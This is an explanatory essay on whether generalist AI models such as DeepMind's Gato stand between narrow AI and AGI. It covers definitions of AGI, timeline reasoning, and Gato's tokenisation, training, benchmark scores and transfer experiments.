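# Do generalist AI models mark a stage between narrow AI and AGI, and what do they imply for AGI timelines?

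## Narrow AI, general AI and the claim that Gato stood between them

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) does one task or one family of tasks, such as playing Go or recognising faces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth and adaptability of a human. A generalist model is a single neural network that performs many kinds of task with one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The best-known early example is Gato, which the Alphabet-owned laboratory DeepMind presented in May 2022. It was trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Some commentators concluded that AI had left its narrow stage and that AGI might now come sooner, but these are separate claims that need different evidence.

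AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind system, is the usual example of narrow AI. It beat the human world champion at Go but can do nothing else, because it takes in only Go positions and puts out only Go moves. For years, most people in the field meant something like this by "AI model". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a systematic review of the terminology, found that definitions from 2016 to 2020 mostly described statistical tools for specific tasks, and that general-purpose models entered the definitions later.

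### Where the term AGI came from

Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad, human-level abilities and wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and the book appeared under that title in 2005. The obvious alternative, "strong AI", implied that existing programs were weak, which seemed wrong for a chess champion like IBM's Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used the term for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

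Goertzel learned some years later that Gubrud had already used the term in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. It is the earliest use he knows of. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. His test was whether a machine could do a person's job, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, regardless of whether it was conscious.

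Goertzel distinguished how general a system's intelligence is from how much intelligence it has. He pointed out that no real system will ever be totally general, though some are more general than others. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, Musser reports that people have since merged the two ideas, so that many who say AGI mean an intelligence beyond the human level. By contrast, Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, clumsy as they were, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

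OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition was too loose for OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, under which Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would lapse once AGI existed. Willison (2026) traces the clause's later history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to documents that the press reported in December 2024, the two companies had agreed that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. In October 2025, they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026, they announced terms that were "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

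AGI has thus meant a replacement for human brains, a breadth of ability, a superhuman mind and a sum of money. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that even the careful scientific definitions measure different things: how well and how broadly a system performs, its profile on a battery of psychological tests, or how efficiently it picks up new skills. Better data about a system will therefore not make these definitions agree. The argument about Gato can start from the loose sense of AGI, human-like breadth and adaptability, because the people who made the argument used the term that way.

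### Grossman's "twilight zone"

Gary Grossman gave the argument its most quotable form in June 2022, in the technology publication VentureBeat. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

1. Until then all AI had been narrow, good at a single dedicated purpose, as AlphaGo was.
2. Gato does many unlike things with one network, and DeepMind designed it to do so.
3. Gato is therefore a significant step beyond narrow AI, even if it does many of its tasks only moderately well.
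4. Gato is not AGI.
5. AI is therefore entering a "twilight zone", an ill-defined area between narrow and general AI, and Gato "may have accelerated the timeline".

Grossman was a senior vice president at Edelman, a communications firm, and led its centre for AI. VentureBeat published his article as a guest post. He had not tested Gato and relied on DeepMind's description and researchers' published reactions, including those of the sceptics Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Jacob Andreas. The article therefore offers an argument but no new data, and its case depends on whether each step of that argument holds.

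The first step of Grossman's argument is the weakest, because his own example counts against it. He grants that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, could write program code as well as prose, which surprised even AI experts. He replies that OpenAI had only meant to build a text generator, whereas DeepMind meant Gato to be broad. But the engineers' intent doesn't change how many things a network can do. Either GPT-3 had already left the narrow class two years before Gato, or doing several different things is not enough to leave it. In both cases, Gato doesn't mark the start of a stage beyond narrow AI.

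By comparison, inferring that a system lies somewhere between narrow AI and AGI takes almost no argument, since anything at neither end of a scale is somewhere in the middle. People had expected a middle before Gato existed. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) foresaw a messy series of small improvements "progressively blurring the lines between narrow AI and AGI". But the inference doesn't show how far a system is from AGI. A forecaster would treat a system one hundredth of the way across very differently from one on the brink of AGI, though both are in between.

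Others denied that Gato was any closer to general AI. In May 2022 The Next Web (2022) called it a bundle of narrow models and compared it to a video game console that can store 600 games, rather than a single game playable in 600 ways. Gato is one network with one set of weights, so the description is literally false, but it might still be right about what the network can do with its skills. Settling that requires defining what would place a system "between" narrow and general AI.

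### Tasks, level and learning

The most obvious measure is the number and variety of tasks a system can do, which is also the measure that Gato's publicity invited. In *Closer to AGI?*, written a few weeks after Gato appeared, Loukides (2022) asked whether general intelligence would take thousands of tasks or millions, and doubted that anyone could even list them. The count also depends on how one defines a task. Fifty Atari games could count as fifty tasks or as one, "playing Atari", and there is no objective way to choose. Later work tries to get around this problem by grouping tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) starts from a taxonomy of human cognition and looks for the aspects that an AI system can match.

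A system's level of performance is separate from its generality. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first language models were general but barely articulate. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a scale on this distinction. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

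The two measures are distinct, but nobody can read off the number without first fixing the level. Morris and colleagues, in wording that *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces, define generality as the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold". In symbols, if $p_i$ is the system's score on task $i$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, the number of tasks it can do is

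$$N(\tau) = \#\{\, i : p_i \ge \tau \,\}$$

and $N$ can only fall, or stay put, as $\tau$ rises. Gato's 604 is the number of tasks in its training data. It is not a value of $N$ for any demanding threshold. There is a trap on the human side as well. Loukides remarks that he plays chess fairly and Go badly, has never learned Chinese chess, and plays the piano but not the violin. People are passable at many things and expert at a few, so anyone who requires AGI to be expert at everything is asking for more than a human.

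Systems also differ in their ability to learn new tasks. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, after allowing for its built-in knowledge, the amount of experience it received and the difficulty of the generalisation. These allowances matter because, with unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, an engineer can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even though it hardly generalises at all. For example, a thousand excellent specialist programs, with a switch that sends each problem to the right one, would perform many tasks at a high level but could not handle a task outside that set. A four-year-old can do far fewer tasks well but can generally learn new ones.

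This shows that Grossman uses two different measures. He describes AGI by its ability to learn, so that a Go champion of that kind could go on to pick up chess or any other game, but he places Gato by counting its tasks. Progress on one measure need not bring a system closer to a goal on the other. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) also mixes the two when it adds a "Broad" column between "Narrow" and "General" to the table of Morris and colleagues. It defines "Broad" as a diverse set of tasks in several domains, and "General" as a wide range of tasks *and* abilities such as learning new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are more consistent. They object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as a choice between narrow and general, and they propose five levels instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares the schemes, explains that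 all five levels depend on the number and diversity of tasks a system has mastered. Their scale therefore does include levels between narrow and general, but it measures only breadth.

Researchers study learning mainly through transfer, which is how training on one task affects performance or learning speed on another. Transfer is positive if it helps and negative if it hurts. A Spanish speaker, for example, learns Italian quickly but also makes Spanish mistakes in it. Researchers usually test transfer by fine-tuning, or training an already trained model further on a small set of examples of a new task. Loukides mentions language models that engineers fine-tuned to write computer code. To measure transfer, an experimenter can fine-tune a generalist, train a fresh network on the same few examples, and compare their scores. A harder test compares the generalist with a fine-tuned specialist,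 a model first trained for a single task or domain similar to the new one. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *gato as the dawn of early agi* insisted on this comparison, arguing that closely related tasks transfer most. If the specialist does as well as the generalist, training on hundreds of unrelated tasks has given the generalist no advantage on the new one.

### Two ways to "accelerate the timeline"

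A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or a related milestone will arrive, usually given as probabilities spread over years. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 70% by 2070 has a median of 2045, with considerable uncertainty in both directions. Public forecasting questions also need resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when a question counts as answered. The $100 billion figure in the OpenAI contract served the same purpose, whether or not it is a good definition of intelligence. Forecasters choose among many targets. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several, including the performance of most economically valuable work, competence in most human professions, and measurable effects on the whole economy.

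Gato could have "accelerated" such a timeline by being evidence. On this reading the date of AGI stays where it always was, and forecasters discover that it is closer than they had thought. Bayes' rule shows how far they should move. Let $H$ be "AGI arrives by 2035" and $E$ the news that one network has handled hundreds of unlike tasks. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

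Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AGI is near, which is odds of 1 to 4. She suspects that unlike tasks interfere with each other in training, and she gives the result a 60% chance of appearing by 2022 if AGI is near and a 30% chance if it is far off. The ratio of those chances is 2, so her odds become 1 to 2 and her probability rises to 33%. A colleague who also starts at 20% but considers the result routine, with a 98% chance either way, has a ratio of 1 and stays at 20%. Anyone who starts at 20% and gives the result a 95% chance overall can't end up above 0.20/0.95, or about 21%. A surprising result also leaves the odds unchanged if it had the same low chance, say 5%, in both cases.

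Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about how surprising Gato was. One found it "surprising and novel" that so many tasks fit into one architecture. Another, whose timeline was already short and did not change, called Gato "about what I would have expected given past progress" and added that people were right to be alarmed about AGI but should have been alarmed already.

The other reading is causal. Gato's existence speeds up later work, so AGI arrives earlier than it would have if DeepMind had never built the system, regardless of what forecasters expected. This could happen because other laboratories copy the method, or because a model becomes good enough to do some of the research itself. A development can change forecasts without changing when AGI arrives, and it can also do the reverse. If a laboratory showed a startling model to one forecaster and then destroyed it, she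 would learn a great deal, but AGI would come no sooner. A cheaper chip that everybody expected would bring AGI forward without changing any forecast on the day it shipped.

Grossman's verb, "accelerated", is causal, but his article doesn't explain how Gato would speed anything up. He does offer evidence. Gato had only 1.18 billion parameters, which left plenty of room to enlarge it, and the DeepMind researcher Nando de Freitas believed that little except scale was missing. Read charitably, Grossman means that Gato gave people a reason to expect AGI earlier. He hedges even this, allowing in the same sentence that AGI "could still be decades into the future".

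More careful forecasters distinguish evidence from causal claims. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The forecaster calculates that if this length doubles every 170 days, AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. That part extrapolates from evidence of a trend. The forecaster then makes a causal claim that automation might start to speed up AI research substantially at around that point. If so, the trend itself would change.

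## How Gato put 604 tasks into one network

Gato works like a language model whose vocabulary includes button presses and motor commands as well as words. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are numbered words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Reed, Żołna and colleagues extended this method to games and robots in *A Generalist Agent* (2022) by turning their data into tokens too. One network can then learn to predict both words and joystick movements, because both are numbers in a sequence.

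### Turning words and torques into tokens

For text, Gato uses a fixed list of 32,000 word pieces, numbered 0 to 31,999. Button presses are already whole numbers, from 0 to 1,023. The two ranges overlap, so the number 7 could mean a button press or a piece of a word, and the network has to infer which from context.

Continuous quantities need rounding first. An example is torque, the turning force that a motor applies at a robot's joint. Gato's designers divided the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins, counted from 0, and added 32,000 to the bin number so that it would not collide with the text. For a value $x$ in that range (with 1 itself going into the last bin), the token is

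$$32{,}000 + \left\lfloor \frac{x+1}{2} \times 1024 \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. A torque of 0.25 gives 1.25/2 = 0.625, and 0.625 × 1,024 = 640, so it falls in bin 640 and becomes token 32,640. To move the robot, the software runs the same calculation backwards. Each bin is only about 0.002 wide, so the rounding costs little precision.

Torques and other actions always lie between −1 and 1, but sensor readings may not. Gato's software squeezes these into the range with a logarithmic formula borrowed from audio processing:

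$$F(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\log(100\,|x| + 1)}{\log(100 \times 256 + 1)}$$

Here $\operatorname{sgn}(x)$ is the sign of the reading. A reading of 10 becomes 0.68 and a reading of 100 becomes 0.91, so the steps are finer for small readings than for large ones. The software cuts off readings beyond 256.

Gato splits images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and takes them in row by row. A small image-processing network turns each patch directly into a vector, the list of numbers that the main network works with. All other tokens are numbers from the vocabulary, and a lookup table gives each one its vector. Training adjusts this table along with the rest of the network.

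All that remains is the order. At each moment, or time step, the observation comes first, then a separator, then the action. If an observation has $k$ text tokens, $m$ image patches and $n$ other values, and the action has $A$ values, then $T$ time steps take up

$$L = T\,(k + m + n + 1 + A)$$

tokens. This adds up quickly. DeepMind's block-stacking robot had two cameras with images of 128 by 128 pixels, which make 128 patches between them. With the separator and five action values, one time step takes at least 134 tokens. Gato's context, the stretch of sequence it can take in at once, is 1,024 tokens, enough for seven such steps. The robot acts 20 times a second, so that is about a third of a second of a stacking attempt that lasts 20 seconds.

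Later robot models kept the binning, usually with 256 bins, until its main weakness became clear in robots that receive many commands per second. At such rates, each command is nearly the same as the one before, and *FAST* (2025) found that models trained on binned actions predict worse as the rate rises. It instead compresses a short run of actions together, much as JPEG compresses a picture, and makes tokens from the result. *ActionPiece* (2026) describes several newer methods in which a network learns the tokens from recorded actions.

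### What the network learns to predict

The tokens go into a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, in which the prediction at each position can draw on every earlier position. Gato's has 24 layers and 1.18 billion parameters. For each position it produces a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Reed and colleagues write the quantity that training reduces, the loss, as

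$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, B) = -\sum_{b=1}^{|B|} \sum_{l=1}^{L} m(b,l)\, \log p_\theta\!\left(s_l^{(b)} \mid s_1^{(b)}, \ldots, s_{l-1}^{(b)}\right)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.
- $B$ is a batch of training sequences, $|B|$ is how many it holds (512 for Gato), and $b$ picks out one of them.
- $L$ is the length of a sequence, 1,024 tokens, and $l$ is a position in it.
- $s_l^{(b)}$ is the token at position $l$ of sequence $b$, and $p_\theta(\ldots)$ is the probability that the network gave it after the tokens before it.
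- $m(b,l)$ is the mask. It equals 1 if the token is text or an action, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the recorded torque is token 32,640. If the network gives that token a probability of 0.5, the token adds 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms), and at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. Image patches and sensor readings add nothing because their mask is 0, so Gato takes them as input but is not trained to predict them.

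The mask is relevant to a disagreement in the LessWrong discussion *a generalist agent new deepmind publication*. One participant objected that Gato cannot simulate what would happen if it tried different actions. Another asked why not, since it is a transformer trained to predict tokens. But the mask excludes most of the tokens that describe an action's consequences from the training loss, so Gato is not directly rewarded for predicting them. It might still learn something about consequences where this helps it choose the next action.

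Training took about four days on 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips. It ran for a million steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 524 billion tokens. A participant in the same discussion estimated that training cost about $49,000 at Google's rental prices, compared with over $11 million for PaLM, a large language model that Google presented the same year.

### How Gato knows which task it faces

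Many of Gato's tasks look alike at first. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the arm and the format of the observations are the same whether the task is to open a drawer or press a button. To identify the task, Gato's designers used demonstrations rather than code numbers, much as people put examples in a language model's prompt. They added an extract from another episode of the same task, from the same source, to the front of a quarter of the training sequences. Half of these extracts came from the end of an episode, which often shows the goal, and the rest came from random points.

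In the control tests, Gato by default received the first 1,024 tokens of another system's successful demonstration of the task. *A Generalist Agent* (2022), DeepMind's announcement of the paper, accurately describes the network as "deciding based on its context" what kind of output to give, but in these tests the context included that demonstration.

After the prompt, the game or robot supplies its first observation. Gato generates an action one token at a time, drawing each token from the probabilities it has computed, so an action with five values takes five draws. Software decodes the tokens into a button press or a set of torques and sends the result to the game or robot, which returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats. Because a long demonstration can fill the context by itself, Reed and colleagues also reused some of the network's internal results from earlier tokens, a technique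 called Transformer-XL. This helped, although they had not used it in training.

### Learning from specialists

Gato learned to play Atari games from recordings of other agents, rather than by playing the games itself. DeepMind trained specialist agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the reward it gets. It recorded part of what they did, mostly while they were still learning, and trained Gato to predict the actions in the recordings. For each Atari game, one agent practised for 200 million steps, and DeepMind kept about 20,000 of its episodes. In a set of simulated walking tasks, each body shape had its own agent. The demonstrations for BabyAI, a grid world where the player follows written instructions, came from a built-in bot that used extra information to play optimally. DeepMind also filtered the recordings, because Gato did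 better when it learned only from episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's total reward.

This is imitation learning, and it makes adding a task easy as long as something else can already do it. One LessWrong participant saw this as Gato's main lesson: anyone who can build specialists for a thousand tasks can now record them all and train one network on the recordings. Critics thought this was the limit of the achievement. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, praised the engineering but saw little of interest in one giant network doing the work of 600 small ones. On the tasks it was trained on, Gato does resemble the previous section's collection of specialist programs with a switch, and only tests on other tasks can show whether it is more than that.

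Reed and colleagues add that nothing in principle prevents training such a network by reinforcement learning as well. They chose imitation for simplicity.

### Where the number 604 comes from

The control tasks listed in the paper add up to 596, and the other eight of the 604 are datasets of text, captioned images and questions about images. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks* divides the 604 into 595 simulated tasks, one real robot, seven datasets that combine images with language, and one of text alone.

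| Source | Tasks | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab (first-person 3D worlds) | 254 | 9.4% |
| DeepMind Control Suite, four versions (simulated bodies) | 110 | 17.8% |
| Atari, two sets of games | 79 | 19.5% |
| BabyAI (written instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 9.1% |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 9.0% |
| Modular RL (walkers with different limbs) | 38 | 8.2% |
| Procgen (randomly generated video games) | 16 | 5.3% |
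| Other control tasks, including block stacking | 8 | 7.0% |
| Text and image datasets | 8 | 14.7% |
| Total | 604 | 100% |

Control data made up 85.3% of what Gato processed in training, and vision and language data made up 14.7%. The task count reflects this mix poorly. MassiveText, a huge collection of web pages, books, news articles and computer code, counts as one task, while the Control Suite counts as 110, partly because many of its exercises appear once with numerical readings, once with camera images, and twice with randomly altered bodies.

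### How well it did them

Reed and colleagues scored each simulated task on a scale where 0% is a random policy, which picks its actions blindly, and 100% is the expert whose recordings Gato learned from. With $G$, $R$ and $E$ for the average returns of Gato, the random policy and the expert,

$$\text{score} = 100\% \times \frac{G - R}{E - R}$$

If random play earns 10 points and the expert earns 110, then 60 points is a score of 50%. $G$ is an average over 50 attempts, and $E$ is the expert's best average over a long run of episodes.

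Gato scored above 50% of the expert score on more than 450 tasks, so $N(50\%)$ is over 450 in the notation of the previous section. The paper gives this as a share of 604 tasks, but the right total is the 595 simulated tasks, because a dataset of captions has no expert score to compare with. The share is about three-quarters either way.

The expert's skill matters more. For DeepMind Lab, which supplies over two-fifths of the simulated tasks, the expert had trained on only 18 levels. DeepMind recorded it on 237 others without training it further. A score of 100% on one of those means matching an agent that was new to the level, which is easier than matching a specialist. Each of the 237 also keeps almost the same map every time, with changes mainly in things like wall colour and lighting, so a network trained on the recordings could do well by memorising the route. According to a LessWrong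 participant's reading of the results, Gato came close to the expert on more than 200 DeepMind Lab tasks. If so, those tasks make up a large part of the 450.

Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 of the 51 standard Atari games, including Pong and Road Runner, and more than doubled it on 11. The specialist agents that supplied its training data scored higher, as did a network of the same size that DeepMind trained only on Atari, which beat the human average on 44 games.

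Gato was usually competent at the tasks it had trained on but seldom as good as the agents it learned from. On BabyAI, it scored over 80% on all but three of the levels. On the hardest level, it got 75%, while two earlier systems trained only on that level, with a million demonstrations, got 77% and 90%. It passed 50% on 44 of the 45 Meta-World tasks and 80% on 35 of them, but 90% on only three. Its results were more uneven on the basic version of the Control Suite, where it exceeded 80% on 18 of the 30 tasks but fell short of 50% on about nine.

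The real robot had to stack a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one, with block shapes that were not in the training data. Gato succeeded in 50.2% of 1,000 attempts, 200 with each of five sets of shapes, and an earlier system built only for this task succeeded in 49%. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the two were level. Gato's success rate ranged from 24.5% on the hardest set to 76.5% on the easiest.

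Gato was much worse with language. Reed and colleagues call its captioning and conversation rudimentary, and they give samples instead of scores. They printed the first three captions Gato produced for each picture. For one picture, the captions described a man biting a kite on a construction site, a big truck in the middle of a road, and a parked truck with a kite painted on the back.

DeepMind chose the conversations by hand, but they are still full of errors. AI Business' *DeepMind's Gato* points out that Gato gives the capital of France as Paris in one example and Marseille in another. The blog post *Apparently I'm gullible when it comes to AIs* (2022) lists more errors, including the claim that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding program, was named after a roof tile at the University of Maryland. The post also reports confident false statements in at least half of the published conversations.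 The paper says that Gato's replies are often wrong, but the announcement shows them without that warning.

This is partly because Gato was trained on little text. A LessWrong participant estimated about 50 billion tokens, against some 300 billion for GPT-3. Gato was also tiny for a language model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, almost 150 times as many. Reed and colleagues expected a larger version to answer better, and DeepMind could surely have afforded one, since Gato's training run cost $49,000.

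The need to control a robot in real time kept Gato small. A video game can be paused while a network computes its next move, but the block-stacking robot needs a new command every 0.05 seconds. Because Gato used the same weights for every task, this time limit also set the size of the network it used to chat and write captions. Even at 1.18 billion parameters, Gato was too slow for the robot with its full context. For the robot tests, Reed and colleagues cut the context to a length of 1, presumably a single time step. If so, Gato chose each movement using only the current camera images and joint readings.

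## Whether Gato learned anything general from its many tasks

If Gato's 604 tasks taught it something general, it should learn a new task faster than a network without that training. Reed and colleagues tested this by keeping four tasks out of the training data and fine-tuning networks on demonstrations of each. The results were mixed, and both sides cited them in the later dispute over whether Gato should be called a "generalist".

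### Four tasks held back

Each of the four tasks came from a different family. In cartpole swing-up, from the Control Suite, a cart slides along a rail to swing a hinged pole upright. In assembly, from Meta-World, a simulated robot arm fits a part onto a peg. The other two were a DeepMind Lab task in which the agent forages for apples in a 3D world and the Atari game Boxing.

A demonstration in the prompt can indicate which of its trained tasks Gato should perform, but Gato's context is too short for it to learn a new task from a prompt. Reed and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on new tasks, using from 1 to 1,000 demonstrations.

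"A Generalist Agent", the paper that introduced Gato, compares four versions of a network with 364 million parameters, about a third of Gato's size, because each version needed its own training run. The first had trained on everything except the held-back tasks. The second had trained only on the new task's own family, such as other Atari games when the new task was Boxing. The third had trained only on text and images, with no games or robots, and the fourth had no prior training.

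The version trained on a single family matters most here, because it stands in for a specialist and so shows whether the unrelated tasks add anything. If $S$ is the score after fine-tuning, the total benefit of Gato's training splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{scratch}} = (S_{\text{family}} - S_{\text{scratch}}) + (S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{family}})$$

Suppose the network scores 20 on a task when trained from scratch, 70 after training on related tasks and 80 after training on all the tasks. Of the 60-point gain, 50 points come from the related tasks and only 10 from adding the others.

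| Held-back task | Own family only | All data | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | Better than scratch | Best | No benefit |
| Assembly | Better than scratch | Best, by a small margin | Worse than scratch |
| DeepMind Lab foraging | Close to the maximum reward | No visible gain over own family | Better than scratch |
| Atari Boxing | Worse than scratch | Worse than scratch | Worse than scratch |

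Training on many tasks helped Gato on cartpole and assembly. The gain most likely came from other control data that, like the data for these two tasks, consists of numerical readings instead of camera images. It probably didn't come from language or photographs, since training on those alone did nothing for cartpole and made assembly worse. The gain is transfer across task families, though these families have a lot in common.

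The foraging result is weaker evidence about breadth than it seems. Training on DeepMind Lab alone brought the network close to the maximum reward of 19, which left almost no room for other data to improve on it. A harder task might have shown a difference. The more interesting finding is that text and images helped here. Reed and colleagues suggest that DeepMind Lab's scenes look natural enough that learning to caption photographs helps a network with them. If so, the network may have carried over the ability to process images, but nothing about foraging or planning a route. Training a version on all the control data that contains no images would help to separate these explanations, but the paper has no such test.

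Every kind of earlier training made the network worse at the Atari game Boxing, even training on dozens of other Atari games. Reed and colleagues attribute this to Boxing's appearance, which is unlike the rest of the data. They also cite earlier research that found transfer between Atari games difficult because the games differ so much in their visuals, controls and strategy. The explanation is reasonable, but accepting it means admitting a limit to Gato's generality, because a person who has played fifty video games would expect to find the next one easier, however odd it looked.

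The experiment used only four tasks, one per family, so nobody can tell whether Boxing is typical of Atari games. Reed and colleagues had asked whether Gato could efficiently solve "a completely new task", but the training data included other tasks from all four families.

### Blue on green

The most impressive transfer result comes from the real robot. All the stacking data in Gato's training showed a red block going onto a blue one. To teach Gato to stack blue on green, Reed and colleagues recorded 500 demonstrations by steering the arm with a 3D mouse, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. After they fine-tuned Gato on these and on some simulated examples of the same task, it succeeded in 60% of its attempts.

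A network that learned the new task from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. It usually moved towards the blue block and occasionally placed it on the green one, but the stack almost never held. This difference matters a lot to a robotics laboratory because robot data is scarce, and a laboratory that changes its hardware normally has to collect new data and train again. Reed and colleagues make this their main practical argument for a generalist.

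The comparison doesn't show that Gato's other 603 tasks contributed to its 60% success rate. The gap between 60% and 0.5% is $S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{scratch}}$, and without a network trained only on stacking, we can't tell how much of it came from the other tasks. Such a network could already approach a block, grip it and let go gently, so it might have reached 60% or higher.

An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that it would have done at least as well. Reed and colleagues repeated the training-data comparison in simulation, using the 364-million-parameter network and the standard red-on-blue task with new block shapes. The version trained only on stacking did best overall. A version trained only on the Control Suite also beat the all-data version in some conditions, including with no fine-tuning. They infer that Gato may not be using what it learned from text when it adapts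 to a robot.

In another stacking result, the full-sized Gato matched the "expert" when fine-tuned on just 10 demonstrations with the new shapes, and passed it with 100 or 1,000. Gato had by then seen the test shapes, whereas the expert had practised only on the training shapes. Some readers drew the stronger conclusion that a generalist had overtaken the best specialist available, but the expert was the baseline that systems are meant to beat in this test. An earlier DeepMind project had already fine-tuned agents on the same task in much the same way.

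### Would a larger Gato have transferred more?

Reed and colleagues also trained versions of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. They scored each version by taking its result on every task as a percentage of the expert's, averaging these within each task family, and then averaging across families. After training on the same amount of data, the larger versions scored clearly higher.

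This is good evidence that a bigger Gato would have done its existing tasks better. It is weaker evidence of generality, because the test used tasks from the training data. The networks could have improved because learning one task helped with others, or because they had more capacity to learn each task separately. An average score can't distinguish between these explanations.

The block-stacking robot provides better evidence. In simulation, larger networks generally needed fewer demonstrations to adapt to new shapes, and the 79-million-parameter network was clearly the worst. One exception was the 364-million-parameter network, which got worse after fine-tuning on a single demonstration, apparently because it overfitted. So size seemed to help Gato adapt, at least within a task it had largely learned already. Nobody had measured whether $S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{family}}$, the part of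 the benefit that comes from breadth, grows with size. Measuring this would have required repeating the held-back experiment at all three sizes, but Reed and colleagues ran it at only one.

Training on many tasks lowered Gato's performance on Atari games. A specialist network of the same size, trained only on Atari, beat the average human on 21 more games than Gato did. The specialist beat the average human on every game where the agents that supplied its training recordings had done so, and fell short on the other seven.

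The Atari comparison suggests that adding new tasks reduced Gato's performance on the old ones, although a participant in the LessWrong discussion of the paper called it "highly non trivial" that this had not happened. Gato may have done worse because it had to fit another 525 tasks into the same weights, and because Atari made up only a fifth of its training, so a specialist trained for as long would have seen about five times as much of it. Reed and colleagues are hopeful that a larger Gato could close the gap. They may well be right, but that would only bring Gato level with a specialist. If Gato had learned much from the other 525 tasks that was useful for Atari, some of it should have shown up as an advantage.

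The Meta-World specialist had 79 million parameters, a fifteenth as many as Gato, and succeeded in 96.6% of attempts on average across all 50 tasks. Gato seldom reached that high a percentage of its experts' scores. The two measures differ, but the smaller network clearly didn't need Gato's breadth to perform well.

### Multi-purpose or general?

Sceptics on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum concluded that Gato was multi-purpose rather than general: it contains many separate skills, and is no more general than the collection of agents whose recordings it learned from. Atari frames, joint readings and English sentences look very different as tokens, so one sceptic guessed that the early layers could identify the kind of task and route the input to weights that have more or less memorised that kind. The proposed test was to see how early in the network a simple classifier could identify the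 task. Even early identification would not settle the matter, because a network can distinguish between tasks and still use the same skills for all of them.

One commenter compared Gato to a cloud drive that holds all the specialist models, with a small script for choosing which one to run. On this view, prompting Gato amounts to picking a file. If no file fits a new task, someone has to fine-tune a model, and with the drive she could start from the closest specialist. She would avoid the cost of training Gato, and the specialist would usually be smaller and cheaper to run. The commenter complained that the paper offered engineers a way to do what they could already do, but with an extra step.

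The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new 'Gato' AI could lead to AGI* repeated the outlet's comparison of Gato with a games console. Both that comparison and the picture of a drive full of specialist models imply that learning the first 600 skills doesn't help with the next one. Taken strictly, the cartpole and assembly results refute this, because data from other families made those tasks easier to learn. The boxing result fits the console comparison perfectly. For block stacking, the comparison poorly describes what fine-tuning achieved, but a drive of specialists that includes one for stacking still looks like the better choice.

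The cloud drive also has a weakness, because there may be no usable models to put on it. In such cases, imitation can produce one from recordings. Those recordings can come from people, as the text and captions in Gato's training did. An engineer could, for example, have people fly a drone around a warehouse and train a network on the flights. Recordings can also come from agents that no longer exist, from search programs too slow to use in practice, or from experts, like the BabyAI bot, that relied on information their imitator will not have.

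A network trained by imitation can also outperform its demonstrators. It can average out a teacher's random mistakes, and it can combine one player's good openings with another's good endgames. The defenders were right about this in principle, but a specialist trained on human recordings can do the same without learning 604 tasks. These replies therefore support imitation learning, while the case for a single generalist still depends on transfer between tasks.

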